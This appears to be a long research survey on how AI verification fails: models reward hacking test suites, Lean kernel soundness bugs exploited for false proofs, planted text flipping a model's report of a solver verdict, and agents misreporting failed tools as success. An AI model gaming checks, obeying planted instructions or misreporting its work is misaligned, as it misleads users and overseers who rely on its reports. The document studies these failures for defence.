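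Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on how fast the model improved. Practice raises p, and honesty can recover if pr/b passes 1 before the model stops attempting proofs. To check this, the researchers compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the checker's initial average rate. In one logic setting with pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in all four lottery runs because better proofs earned no extra reward.

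Raising the reward for honesty much further caused the opposite error, because the reward for finding bugs also led the models to report bugs in correct programs. At pr/b = 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, and said the rest had bugs.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for proven bugs and cutting it once the model is good at finding them. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, whereas those trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and never got back above 47%. When a checker can test both answers, as it can in the logic problems, a simpler remedy is to reward only proven answers, which kept honesty there between 90% and 99.5%. The experiments used small models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately rewarded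 unproven claims.

### After the patch

Helff and colleagues tested most directly whether tightening a rule ends the cheating. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker. With the ordinary checker, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

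This shows that the repair prevented the known shortcut, but the gap could not have revealed a new one, because it counts only answers that pass the ordinary check and fail after renaming. A long rule that described each eastbound train by its colours and lengths could pass both checks without capturing the pattern, and the gap would still be zero. Zhang's experiment has a similar limitation, because it used the extra tests for both the stricter reward and the final score.

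ImpossibleBench studied several kinds of cheating at once. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, which worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, but models could still special-case the tests or rig comparisons. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but worsened results on honest tasks.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that giving 22 models stricter instructions on cybersecurity tasks cut cheating by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. The cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test system. However, an instruction is a much weaker barrier than a change to the checker.

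In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, without lowering the models' task success. Rajan reports in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* that an automated process of attack and repair cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking one benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

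Large repairs can still leave many gaps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With access to the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, only 237 of those results held up. The developers cut off the network, removed the old versions of the code that contained the fixes, made the grader undo any changes to the tests, and revised many of the tasks. Rajan reports that the whole repair took engineers 404 hours, and then found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch. In one of them, a security option that should have rejected all untrusted arguments rejected only the two in the tests. Those gaps probably existed before the repair, so they show where an attacker could go next, but they aren't evidence that any attacker has gone there.

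Better tests are hard to write. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known cheats, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the reference fix. An AI judge reported that the tests had repaired seven of eight faulty tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Researchers could settle the matter by taking a model that has learned one exploit, closing the gap that allowed it, continuing the training, and using an independent measure to look for new exploits. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest cases are in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* and Gaia2, described earlier, where a repair stopped the known exploit in later training.

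Stricter tests can also reject honest work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from a popular training set. In 1,091 of them, the tests rejected a patch that followed a reasonable reading of the task, usually because they checked for a detail that wasn't in the description. The main repair was to add the missing requirement to the task and leave the tests unchanged.

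## Can the checking software itself be broken?

A proof checker examines every step of a proof, whereas a test suite checks only a sample of cases. To get a correctly stated but false theorem accepted, an attacker therefore has to exploit a bug in the checker itself. People and AI models found several such bugs in 2026.

### What the kernel does

People usually write Lean proofs in a rich language with convenient notation and automated proof methods, and a program called the *elaborator* translates them into the much plainer language that Lean's kernel checks. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that the richer language could in principle produce any deduction, including a wrong one, but that the kernel checks the result.

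In the kernel's language, a general rule works like a function. The invented shop's refund rule, that every unopened item qualifies, takes two inputs, an item and a proof that this item is unopened, and returns a proof that the item qualifies for a refund. If someone supplies the blender and a proof that the kettle is unopened, the kernel has to detect the mismatch. This check is called *type checking*. A long proof consists of many such functions nested inside one another.

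The book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. A small kernel leaves less code to trust and makes it easier for other people to write their own versions. The main independent version is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

A kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement is a *soundness bug*, and one is enough to prove anything. Suppose it yields proofs of both A and not-A. From A, "A or P" follows for any statement P. Not-A rules out the first option, so P must be true. P could be a famous conjecture, its opposite, or a claim that a bank's software has no faults.

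The fault could also lie in the logic that the kernel implements. Then every correct kernel would accept a proof of a false statement, and fixing the logic would mean changing rules that existing proofs rely on. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if standard set theory, extended with some assumptions about very large infinite sets, is also free of them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a Lean certificate therefore still depends on an unproved assumption.

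The flaws found in 2026 were more ordinary programming mistakes. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, during its release history. Lean 4's kernel added features to make it faster, such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

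On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean team pushed a fix one hour later.

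The kernel mishandled certain definitions that refer to themselves, such as a folder defined as something that can contain a list of folders. It converts such a definition into a simpler one before checking it, but one kind of input disappeared during the conversion and was never type-checked. In the shop example, someone could put the proof about the kettle in the part that the kernel didn't check.

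Nanoda did check that input, but the old version had an unrelated bug that left a name unverified. The disproof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression the kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggests that models strong enough to find such a bug had only just become available.

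According to the Lean release notes (2026), the exploit also worked against Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from people who might cheat. Comparator isolates the submitted code, exports the proof as inert text and compares its statement with a trusted one, but it still needs a kernel to check the proof.

Probably few people believed the disproof for long. According to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a bet on Lean's security, anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the cheat. The commenter adds that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses a rival proof checker that he co-wrote.

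### Other flaws found in 2026

A few days before the Collatz report, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug was less serious because exploiting it required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes, such code already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted, and Comparator was not affected.

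After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. This led to six repairs in Lean 4.33.0, three of which are classed in Lean's notes as fixes for soundness bugs. One of those bugs affected Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Selsam reported three more soundness bugs that Lean 4.34.0 fixed in September. In one, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could change its later answers. In another, it skipped a safeguard when it could not determine what kind of thing an expression was. The third was in the software that runs the kernel, where a memory-management counter could overflow. All three needed a deliberately constructed input, so an ordinary proof would not trigger them.

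These releases fixed eight soundness bugs in under two months. The bugs were found because people and AI models had started looking much harder, so they aren't evidence that Lean was getting worse.

Proof assistants other than Lean also have such bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven in the kernel of Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq. VulnCheck's *Universe checking state desynchronised after module close* describes a Rocq flaw that could leave a safety check switched off while Rocq reported that it was on. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, a record of the same flaw, lists no available fix. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs since version 8.0, including unfixed ones.

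#### A false proof that left a trace

The security company Trail of Bits was trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6 when it found a way to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The false proof was widely shared, but it did not involve a kernel bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) explains that Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text, and that the logical definition and the faster compiled code gave different results for one unusual input. Using both results in the same proof produced a contradiction.

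This is the same kind of fault as the one in Gemini CLI, where the check and the shell interpreted a command differently. Lean lets users rely on compiled code in a proof but records this as an extra axiom. Anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the false proof would have seen it, but a kernel bug might not leave such a trace. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

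### Is a second checker worth having?

De Moura argues that the Collatz case supports independent checkers, because the exploit needed two separate bugs in two programs and failed against an up-to-date nanoda. Lean's June 2026 presentation argued more generally that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs neither would catch alone.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws the opposite lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He objects that the independent checker nanoda was fooled too, and he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. An independent check also requires storing the complete proof, which he compares to "driving everywhere pulling a spare car on a trailer".

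The bugs found since then give a fuller picture:

| Bug in Lean's official kernel or the software that runs it | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked input (the Collatz case) | A week-old version accepted the proof because of its own bug. |
| Mistakes that OpenAI's AI found after the Collatz case | It caught all of them. |
| Stored comparisons (September) | It caught both exploits. |
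| Skipped safeguard (September) | It accepted the false proof. |
| Overflowing counter (September) | It was unaffected, because it doesn't use the same underlying software. |

Nanoda would therefore have protected its users from most of these bugs. This doesn't quite refute Paulson's historical claim, because an AI found the bugs and nanoda rejected the exploits only afterwards. Nobody seems to have discovered any of these bugs by noticing that nanoda and the kernel gave different results.

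The table also shows that the two kernels don't fail independently. As a made-up example, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a usable bug in each kernel. If these chances were independent, the attacker could fool both only 1% of the time. A mistake common to both kernels, like the skipped safeguard, raises that figure, as does an AI that can search both at once.

Some checkers are less independent than they look. Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, had the Collatz bug in common with the official kernel. According to Lean Kernel Arena's page on lean4lean, the two probably share some bugs because lean4lean derives from the official kernel.

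#### Paulson's alternative

Paulson prefers an older design, which Robin Milner developed about half a century ago. In this design, the programming language lets code outside the kernel create theorems only through the kernel's basic rules, so the system does not need to store proofs for later checking. Systems such as HOL Light and HOL4 also start from very few principles. Their developers derive features like self-referring definitions from those principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in a derivation cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has support for such definitions built in, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel.

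This is a good argument for a smaller kernel, but Paulson says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few. For maximum security he suggests Candle, a version of HOL Light that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Kumar's company uses Candle.

Stored proofs have an advantage against attackers, however, because a checker can read them in a separate process without running any of the attacker's code. Milner's design relies on the programming language to keep hostile code away from the kernel, but such code may be able to tamper with the computer's memory. In the forum discussion *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), the Lean developer Henrik Böving suspects that a skilled attacker could get round similar protection in Rocq.

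Storing proofs takes space, as Paulson says, but rechecking them can be quick. On Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, the stored proofs in Mathlib take up 5.9 GB. The official kernel needed about 34 minutes of processor time to check them in late November 2026, and the fastest independent checker needed about one minute.

#### Proving the kernel correct

Lean's developers are also adopting some of what Paulson recommends. One of their tools, lean-inductive-models, is a step towards translating Lean's complicated definitions into simpler ones that a smaller checker could handle. It caught both exploits of the stored-comparison bug.

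Carneiro is trying to prove that lean4lean correctly implements Lean's logic. The proof is unfinished and had not yet covered the definitions involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura says completing that part would have exposed the bug. Bugs in the CompCert compiler likewise turned up in its unproved front end.

### Are proof checkers ready for attackers?

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that people should not treat proof assistants as a secure barrier against AI systems that cheat. Some of its examples are deliberate features, such as an option in the proof assistant ACL2 that lets users declare that they take responsibility for soundness and then make it prove that 1 + 1 = 3. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might not use this feature as sensibly as a careful colleague would. The post also counts 9 open and 74 closed reports of proofs of falsehood in Agda,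 another proof assistant.

A commenter replied that proof assistants are still much closer to being secure than other systems. The commenter attributed Lean's weaknesses to a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, and so considered Lean a promising system to repair and then train AI models against. One of the post's authors agreed with all of this. The commenter later noticed that Comparator already existed for this purpose.

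Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different checks. Böving describes everyday Lean as a fast version that assumes its user is "kind and well intended". He says it has severe and probably unfixable problems when the user is hostile, which is why separate checkers exist. The AI company Axiom similarly warns in *verify_proof* that a creative adversary could make an invalid proof look valid to its own fast proof-checking service. It recommends slower, isolated checks for untrusted code.

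So the green tick in a mathematician's editor is weak evidence that a stranger's proof is correct. A check with Comparator and several current kernels is much stronger evidence, but the Collatz bug and the skipped safeguard show that it can fail too.

#### A bet on the next false proof

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* has two authors, who have bet $256, for charity, on whether a false proof will deceive experts within a year. Max, a formal methods researcher, wins only if an AI-generated proof passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean users before anyone finds the flaw. The proof may exploit a bug or a subtly wrong statement.

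Max expects AI companies to train models on Lean proofs and those models to learn to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs at the Mathlib Initiative, agrees that models will cheat and that more bugs will turn up, but thinks the community would notice in time. To go unnoticed, an exploit that gets past the kernel must also get past every other tool. The invalid definition in the Collatz disproof, for instance, produces an error if someone writes it as ordinary Lean code, because the elaborator makes the check that the kernel omitted.

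Some people suggested blocking the Collatz exploit by restricting the programs that can send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could bypass the elaborator in other ways, such as by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to be secure without the elaborator, although the elaborator can help investigators find a cheat.

Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof. The purported Collatz disproof drew suspicion because the problem is famous, but a false lemma somewhere in millions of lines of AI-written code would attract less attention.

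### How this target compares with the others

Soundness bugs are rarer than gaps in test suites or errors in translation. Finding one usually takes specialist knowledge, though AI models have made it easier.

A soundness bug is far more useful to an attacker than a bad test. A gap in one program's tests helps only with that program, whereas a usable bug in the kernel can "prove" any statement in any field, much like a universal jailbreak. But using the bug to prove a surprising claim is likely to expose it, and it becomes far less useful once people install the fix.

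Repairs to checking software also hold up better than repairs at most other stages. After developers train a classifier to recognise one disguise, attackers can try another, but when the Lean team adds a missing check to the kernel, it applies to every later proof. Anyone can also run the new kernel on old proofs to see whether they relied on the bug. Lean Kernel Arena keeps past exploits as tests. In late November 2026, its collection contained 97 invalid proofs, and 15 of 36 checker entries rejected them all, including the official kernel and nanoda. The other 21 each accepted or declined to judge at least one. These tests mostly cover known kinds of mistake, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered ones.

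The repairs protect only people who install them, and the Collatz disproof worked partly because of an out-of-date copy of nanoda. The first fix may also be incomplete. The Lean team followed its one-hour repair with a stricter rule about the same inputs.

A soundness bug might be more useful to a model in training than to a human fraudster, since the model could use it to earn a reward on every problem without anyone reading the proofs. Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or whether some emerged when a model was reward hacking. Models may also have easier ways to cheat, since the one in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* apparently cheated without a kernel bug.

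## Can a correct verdict be reversed before anyone reads it?

Even a bug-free kernel or solver protects only the verdict, not the language model's report of it. In June 2026, Huang and Deng measured how often planted text makes the model report the opposite of what the solver found.

### Two ways to reverse a conclusion

Huang and Deng divide such a system into three steps. First, a language model translates the user's question into a logical formula. Next, a solver decides whether the formula is *satisfiable* (some choice of true or false for each variable makes it true), and a separate program confirms the verdict. Finally, a language model describes the result to the user.

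Huang and Deng isolate the narration by assuming that the translation is faithful and the verdict is correct. The attacker can only plant text inside the formula or next to it.

One of their examples is a formula with three clauses:

(x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula could describe a check on the invented shop's refund program, where x means that the program refunds an opened item and y means that it refunds a late one. The first clause is true if the program makes at least one of these mistakes, and the other two are both true only if it makes neither. No choice of x and y satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the program is safe.

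The narrating model reports the verdict and then states a conclusion for the shop's owner. In a *compliant flip*, it gets both wrong: "The formula is satisfiable, so the program is unsafe." In a *stealthy flip*, it reports the verdict correctly but draws the wrong conclusion: "The formula is unsatisfiable, so the program is unsafe." An owner who doesn't know that "unsatisfiable" means the program is safe would not notice the contradiction.

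### Which monitors catch a flip

A developer could add a program that monitors the model's answers. Huang and Deng compare three designs:

- The *verdict monitor* compares the verdict in the answer with the solver's verdict.
- The *consistency monitor* compares the conclusion with the verdict in the answer.
- The *conclusion monitor* compares the conclusion with the solver's verdict.

| Answer about the refund program | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
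|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so safe" (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| "Satisfiable, so unsafe" (compliant flip) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| "Unsatisfiable, so unsafe" (stealthy flip) | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The conclusion monitor provably catches every flip without rejecting any correct conclusion. To do this, a monitor provably needs both the conclusion and the solver's verdict, because it must treat two answers alike if it receives the same information about both. The verdict monitor receives "unsatisfiable" from both the model and the solver whether the answer is correct or a stealthy flip, so it can't reject the flip without also rejecting the correct answer. The consistency monitor never receives the solver's verdict, so it can't distinguish a compliant flip from a correct answer about a satisfiable formula.

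Running the verdict and consistency monitors together would also catch both kinds of flip, because between them they have all the information. But they would reject some answers that misstate the verdict and still reach the right conclusion.

The conclusion monitor has to work out which conclusion follows from the verdict, so the system might as well print that conclusion and ignore the model's version. Huang and Deng prove that a perfect monitor and this remedy both exist exactly when a program can compute the conclusion from the verdict. Printing the conclusion directly removes all flips, whatever text an attacker plants, but it cannot correct a faulty translation.

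Printing also avoids the need for a monitor to find the model's conclusion. In the experiment, a simple program could do this because the models had to end with the verdict and conclusion on separate lines. Finding the conclusion in ordinary prose might take another language model, which planted text could also mislead.

### The experiment

Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The formulas had only 8 or 10 variables, so a program could try every combination to confirm that a formula was unsatisfiable. Each model received the question, the formula, the confirmed verdict and an explanation of what each verdict meant. Without planted text, four of the models always gave the right conclusion, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed the verdict in 4 of 240 answers.

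With planted text, the models reversed 295 of 480 conclusions (61%). The researchers used four kinds of text and repeated the test with a warning in the models' instructions that the formula and notes were untrusted and that they should rely on the verdict.

| Planted text | Flips, no warning | Stealthy flips, no warning | Flips with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open instruction inside the formula | 70% | 57% | 7% |
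| Supposed correction inside the formula | 47% | 18% | 14% |
| Open instruction in a note | 57% | 27% | 17% |
| Note claiming that colleagues agree | 71% | 39% | 18% |
| All four | 61% | 35% | 14% |

Huang and Deng argue that the models were not simply obeying commands, because the note about colleagues worked at least as well as the open instructions. But that note also includes a polite request to word the summary accordingly. The supposed correction was the only text that contained no request, and it was the least effective. It still reversed nearly half of the conclusions, so a false statement can reverse a conclusion without an instruction.

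By the researchers' own counts, the warning reduced stealthy flips by about 79% and compliant flips by about 75%, although they also write that it barely helps against stealthy flips. About half of the remaining flips were stealthy, and a verdict monitor would have missed those stealthy flips.

The models differed widely. In a separate test without planted text, a user claimed to have worked out the opposite result by hand, and the researchers recorded how often the model then contradicted the confirmed verdict.

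| Model | Contradicted the verdict under user pressure | Flips from planted text | Same, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17% | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | no result (ran out of time) | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23% | 28% | 1% |

Users never argued OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B out of a verdict, but it was the most vulnerable of the five narrators to planted text. A developer who tests only user arguments could therefore choose this model without discovering that weakness.

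The warning was also weaker against attackers who knew about it. Planted text claiming that the warning did not apply reversed 43% of conclusions with the warning in place and 64% without it. Text that imitated a system message reversed 22%.

These figures come from small models, templated text, and yes-or-no questions answered in a single exchange. Real attackers could try many wordings or aim for partial distortion instead of complete reversal.

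### Would stronger models resist?

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with leading models. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closest. It tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as analysts of unfamiliar software, and text planted in a program led them to make a false claim about it. In all 32 cases, a rule-based check found that the claim lacked independent support because the apparent evidence came from one source, but the free-text part of the report still repeated the claim.

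The models had written that text before the check returned its verdict, so they were not misreporting a verdict they had received. The report would still have misled its reader. Santos-Grueiro then had a program write the final reports using only the claims and the status the check had assigned them. All 864 reports matched the check's decisions.

Other tests measure how easily planted text influences leading models, though the models in these tests aren't reporting a solver's verdict. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to take over 13 models with planted instructions. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These rates are much lower than 61%, but the task was harder because the attacker had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign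 of it in the model's final answer.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example of a much simpler manipulation that worked far more often. The models had to add two people's weights, and a planted sentence gave one weight as a pound less than the problem implied. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to fit the sentence in 9 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. All three models detected the contradiction, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually treated the planted number as a correction. That reading is defensible because the problem was ambiguous, and the example covers only one problem. A planted "correction" to a solver's verdict might work the same way, though a model that recognizes the verdict as authoritative has less reason to accept it.

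#### Misreporting without an attacker

Leading models also misreport results when nobody has planted anything. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a request and a record of a tool failing to carry it out, such as a test program that had crashed. The models wrongly reported success in 22.8% of their answers. The rate was 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34% for Claude Sonnet 5.

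In the first three models tested, false reports of success occurred mostly in tasks where the user demanded a definite choice or asked the model to hide the failure. They were close to zero when the user applied no pressure. Telling models to be open about failures cut the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring separate fields for the status, the evidence, the limitation and the next step cut it to 0.8%, and the share of useful answers rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. However, every task involved a failed tool, so the test can't show whether the fixed format also makes models report failure when a tool has worked.

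Reporting errors are common in real work too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) that coding agents wrote for developers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

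### Answers that a verdict does not determine

Direct printing also works when a check has more than two possible results. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists several for its solver-based checks, including valid, invalid, satisfiable and impossible. An application receives the result as data, so it could print a fixed sentence for each one. If the shop's payments desk is also a program, it can act on the result without a sentence.

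The same approach can protect numbers. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that a language model tag each number with the data record it came from. The program that displays the answer compares the number with the record and adds a "verified" mark if they match, so planted text cannot forge the mark. If the record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%, the program would mark "5.7%" as verified, but would mark "6%" only if the rules allowed rounding to a whole number.

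The mark covers only the number, so a model could write that growth "collapsed to 5.7%" and the figure would still pass. Solatorio warns that readers may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer.

#### Explanations

A verdict of "unsatisfiable" does not determine how to explain the result to a shop owner. Huang and Deng conclude that no check on the output can stop an attacker when the verdict doesn't determine the answer. This holds for a check that has only the verdict, but a solver or proof checker often produces more than a verdict.

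*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a way to check an explanation against the certificate, a structured record of why a verdict holds. The paper's certificates concern financial procedures and might list the steps from a customer's application to a forbidden payment. One AI model writes an explanation, and another tries to rebuild the certificate from the explanation alone. A program then compares the rebuilt certificate with the original. If the explanation mentions a step that never occurred, that step should appear in the rebuilt certificate and expose the error.

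On 420 certificates, the best pair of general-purpose language models produced explanations that passed this test 76.1% of the time. A small specialised network that copies step names directly from the certificate reached 90.0%, but for many certificates its answer could be selected from 37 attempts using the same rebuilding process that later graded it. With one fixed setting, the network reached 61.7%.

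Nobody attacked the system in these tests. The network that rebuilds the certificate is another translator, so it might overlook a misleading phrase or correct an error, as the models that translated proofs into Lean often did. Fixed templates avoid invented facts, but someone has to write one for each kind of certificate.

Printing the verdict directly does not protect the model's explanation beside it. The shop's website could correctly display "Refund refused" above a message in which the model, misled by planted text, congratulates the customer on the refund. The two statements would conflict, and the customer might reasonably rely on the friendlier one.

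#### Advice

Advice depends on many facts and judgements, and often there is no verdict to print. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three lightweight commercial models. The models gave unsafe or unsuitable recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations when the researchers added hidden text to the patient's messages, compared with 4 of 108 without it.

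The researchers then tried to get three leading models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. The attacker in this test could alter the patient's messages, which gives more control than planting text in a document.

A fixed rule could deal with the thalidomide case. The application could check every recommended drug against a list of those unsafe in pregnancy and print a warning that the model can't remove. But the models also recommended the opioid oxycodone for coughs and headaches, and red ginseng to patients with cancer. Whether a treatment suits a patient often depends on the diagnosis, the dose and the alternatives, which a short list of forbidden drugs doesn't account for.

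## How can the new weak points be audited?

To audit one stage of a system, a tester gives it cases with known right answers and counts the mistakes. This is easy for a rule with two fields but hard for a translation, where someone has to decide what the original text means. Developers often leave that decision to a language model, which can also be persuaded.

### Translations

A common test of translations into Lean uses two extra language models. One translates the formal statement back into English, and the other judges whether the result matches the original. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, repeated this test on Herald, a translation model with a reported accuracy of 97% on a standard set of maths problems. Their AI judge also approved 97% of the translations, but when they checked by hand, only 67% were correct. So at most 69%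 of the translations the judge approved were correct (67/97).

#### Round-trip verification

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a solver for the comparison. A language model makes three translations, with no memory of the earlier ones:

original text → formula 1 → new text → formula 2

The solver then checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. In a test on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, 45% to 66% passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. An AI judge then looked for the faulty step in each failure and the model redid that step, which raised the pass rate to between 78% and 95%.

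A separate small model compared the original rules with the new text. When one model did both the translating and the judging, this comparison found a serious change of meaning in 9% to 24% of the rules that passed and 14% to 46% of those that failed.

Passing is only weak evidence of a faithful translation, because the second and third translations start from formula 1, without the original text. Suppose the first translation turns "something in the order is unopened" into "everything in the order is unopened". If the later translations are accurate, they reproduce this mistake and the formulas match. A mismatch shows that one of the later translations changed the meaning. It casts doubt on the first translation only because a rule that confuses a model once may well confuse it again.

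Comparing the new text with the original and finding the faulty step both still require a language model. When Amrollahi and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to check the steps in order, it attributed 85% of the traffic-law failures to the first translation. That fell to 9% when they removed the instruction.

#### Comparison with fixed parses

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks the formula a language model writes for a sentence without using a language model as the judge. The system analyses each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, and a fixed program turns every possible reading into a formula. A solver then compares these formulas with the language model's.

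Working from all the readings matters because many sentences are ambiguous. "A clerk checks every refund" can mean either of these:

∃x (Clerk(x) ∧ ∀y (Refund(y) → Checks(x, y)))

∀y (Refund(y) → ∃x (Clerk(x) ∧ Checks(x, y)))

In the first reading, one clerk checks all the refunds, while in the second, different clerks may check different refunds. FOL-Proof accepts a translation that matches either reading and rejects one only after a complete search finds no match. If it finds no match but the search is incomplete, it gives no verdict.

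The researchers tested several methods on correct formulas and on copies with one deliberate error. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are standard collections of logic problems, and Clark and Katz built LongFaithCheck from longer sentences. Each cell gives the share of correct formulas accepted, then the share of wrong ones accepted.

| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
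| One AI judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 80.1% / 2.2% | 94.6% / 1.6% | 98.8% / 50.1% |
| Majority of three AI judges | 99.4% / 38.9% | 97.1% / 35.1% | 99.9% / 73.2% |
| Round-trip verification | 90.3% / 78.0% | 94.2% / 84.0% | 0.9% / 1.2% |

Most of the wrong formulas in the first two collections passed the round trip, which is what we would expect if it mainly tests the later translations. But the models were small, and larger ones would probably judge better.

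FOL-Proof scored perfectly on the first two collections partly because the researchers started from correct formulas that it had already accepted. In a separate test on ProofWriter, it accepted 77.8% of the correct formulas and gave no verdict on the rest.

Its few errors on translations that models had produced were false acceptances. In some of them, it accepted "no A is P" as a reading of "some A is not P", a reading that the grammar allows but few speakers intend. If it accepted that reading of "some item in the order is not opened", every item would count as unopened, and the customer with the used blender would get a refund.

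The main drawback is that many problems go unanswered. When the researchers let a reasoning program answer only if FOL-Proof had accepted every sentence in a problem, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter problems, 56.7% of PrOntoQA problems and 70.2% of those in a third collection. The system handles only part of English, and someone has to configure it for each new subject, which the researchers did with a language model's help. As with failed translations, an application has to treat a missing verdict as a refusal.

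#### Numerical and vacuity checks

For mathematical statements, *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds two tests to a pair of AI reviews. One, the *numerical check*, converts a Lean statement into ordinary calculations and tests whether it holds for sample values. This usually exposes a wrong sign in an equation at once.

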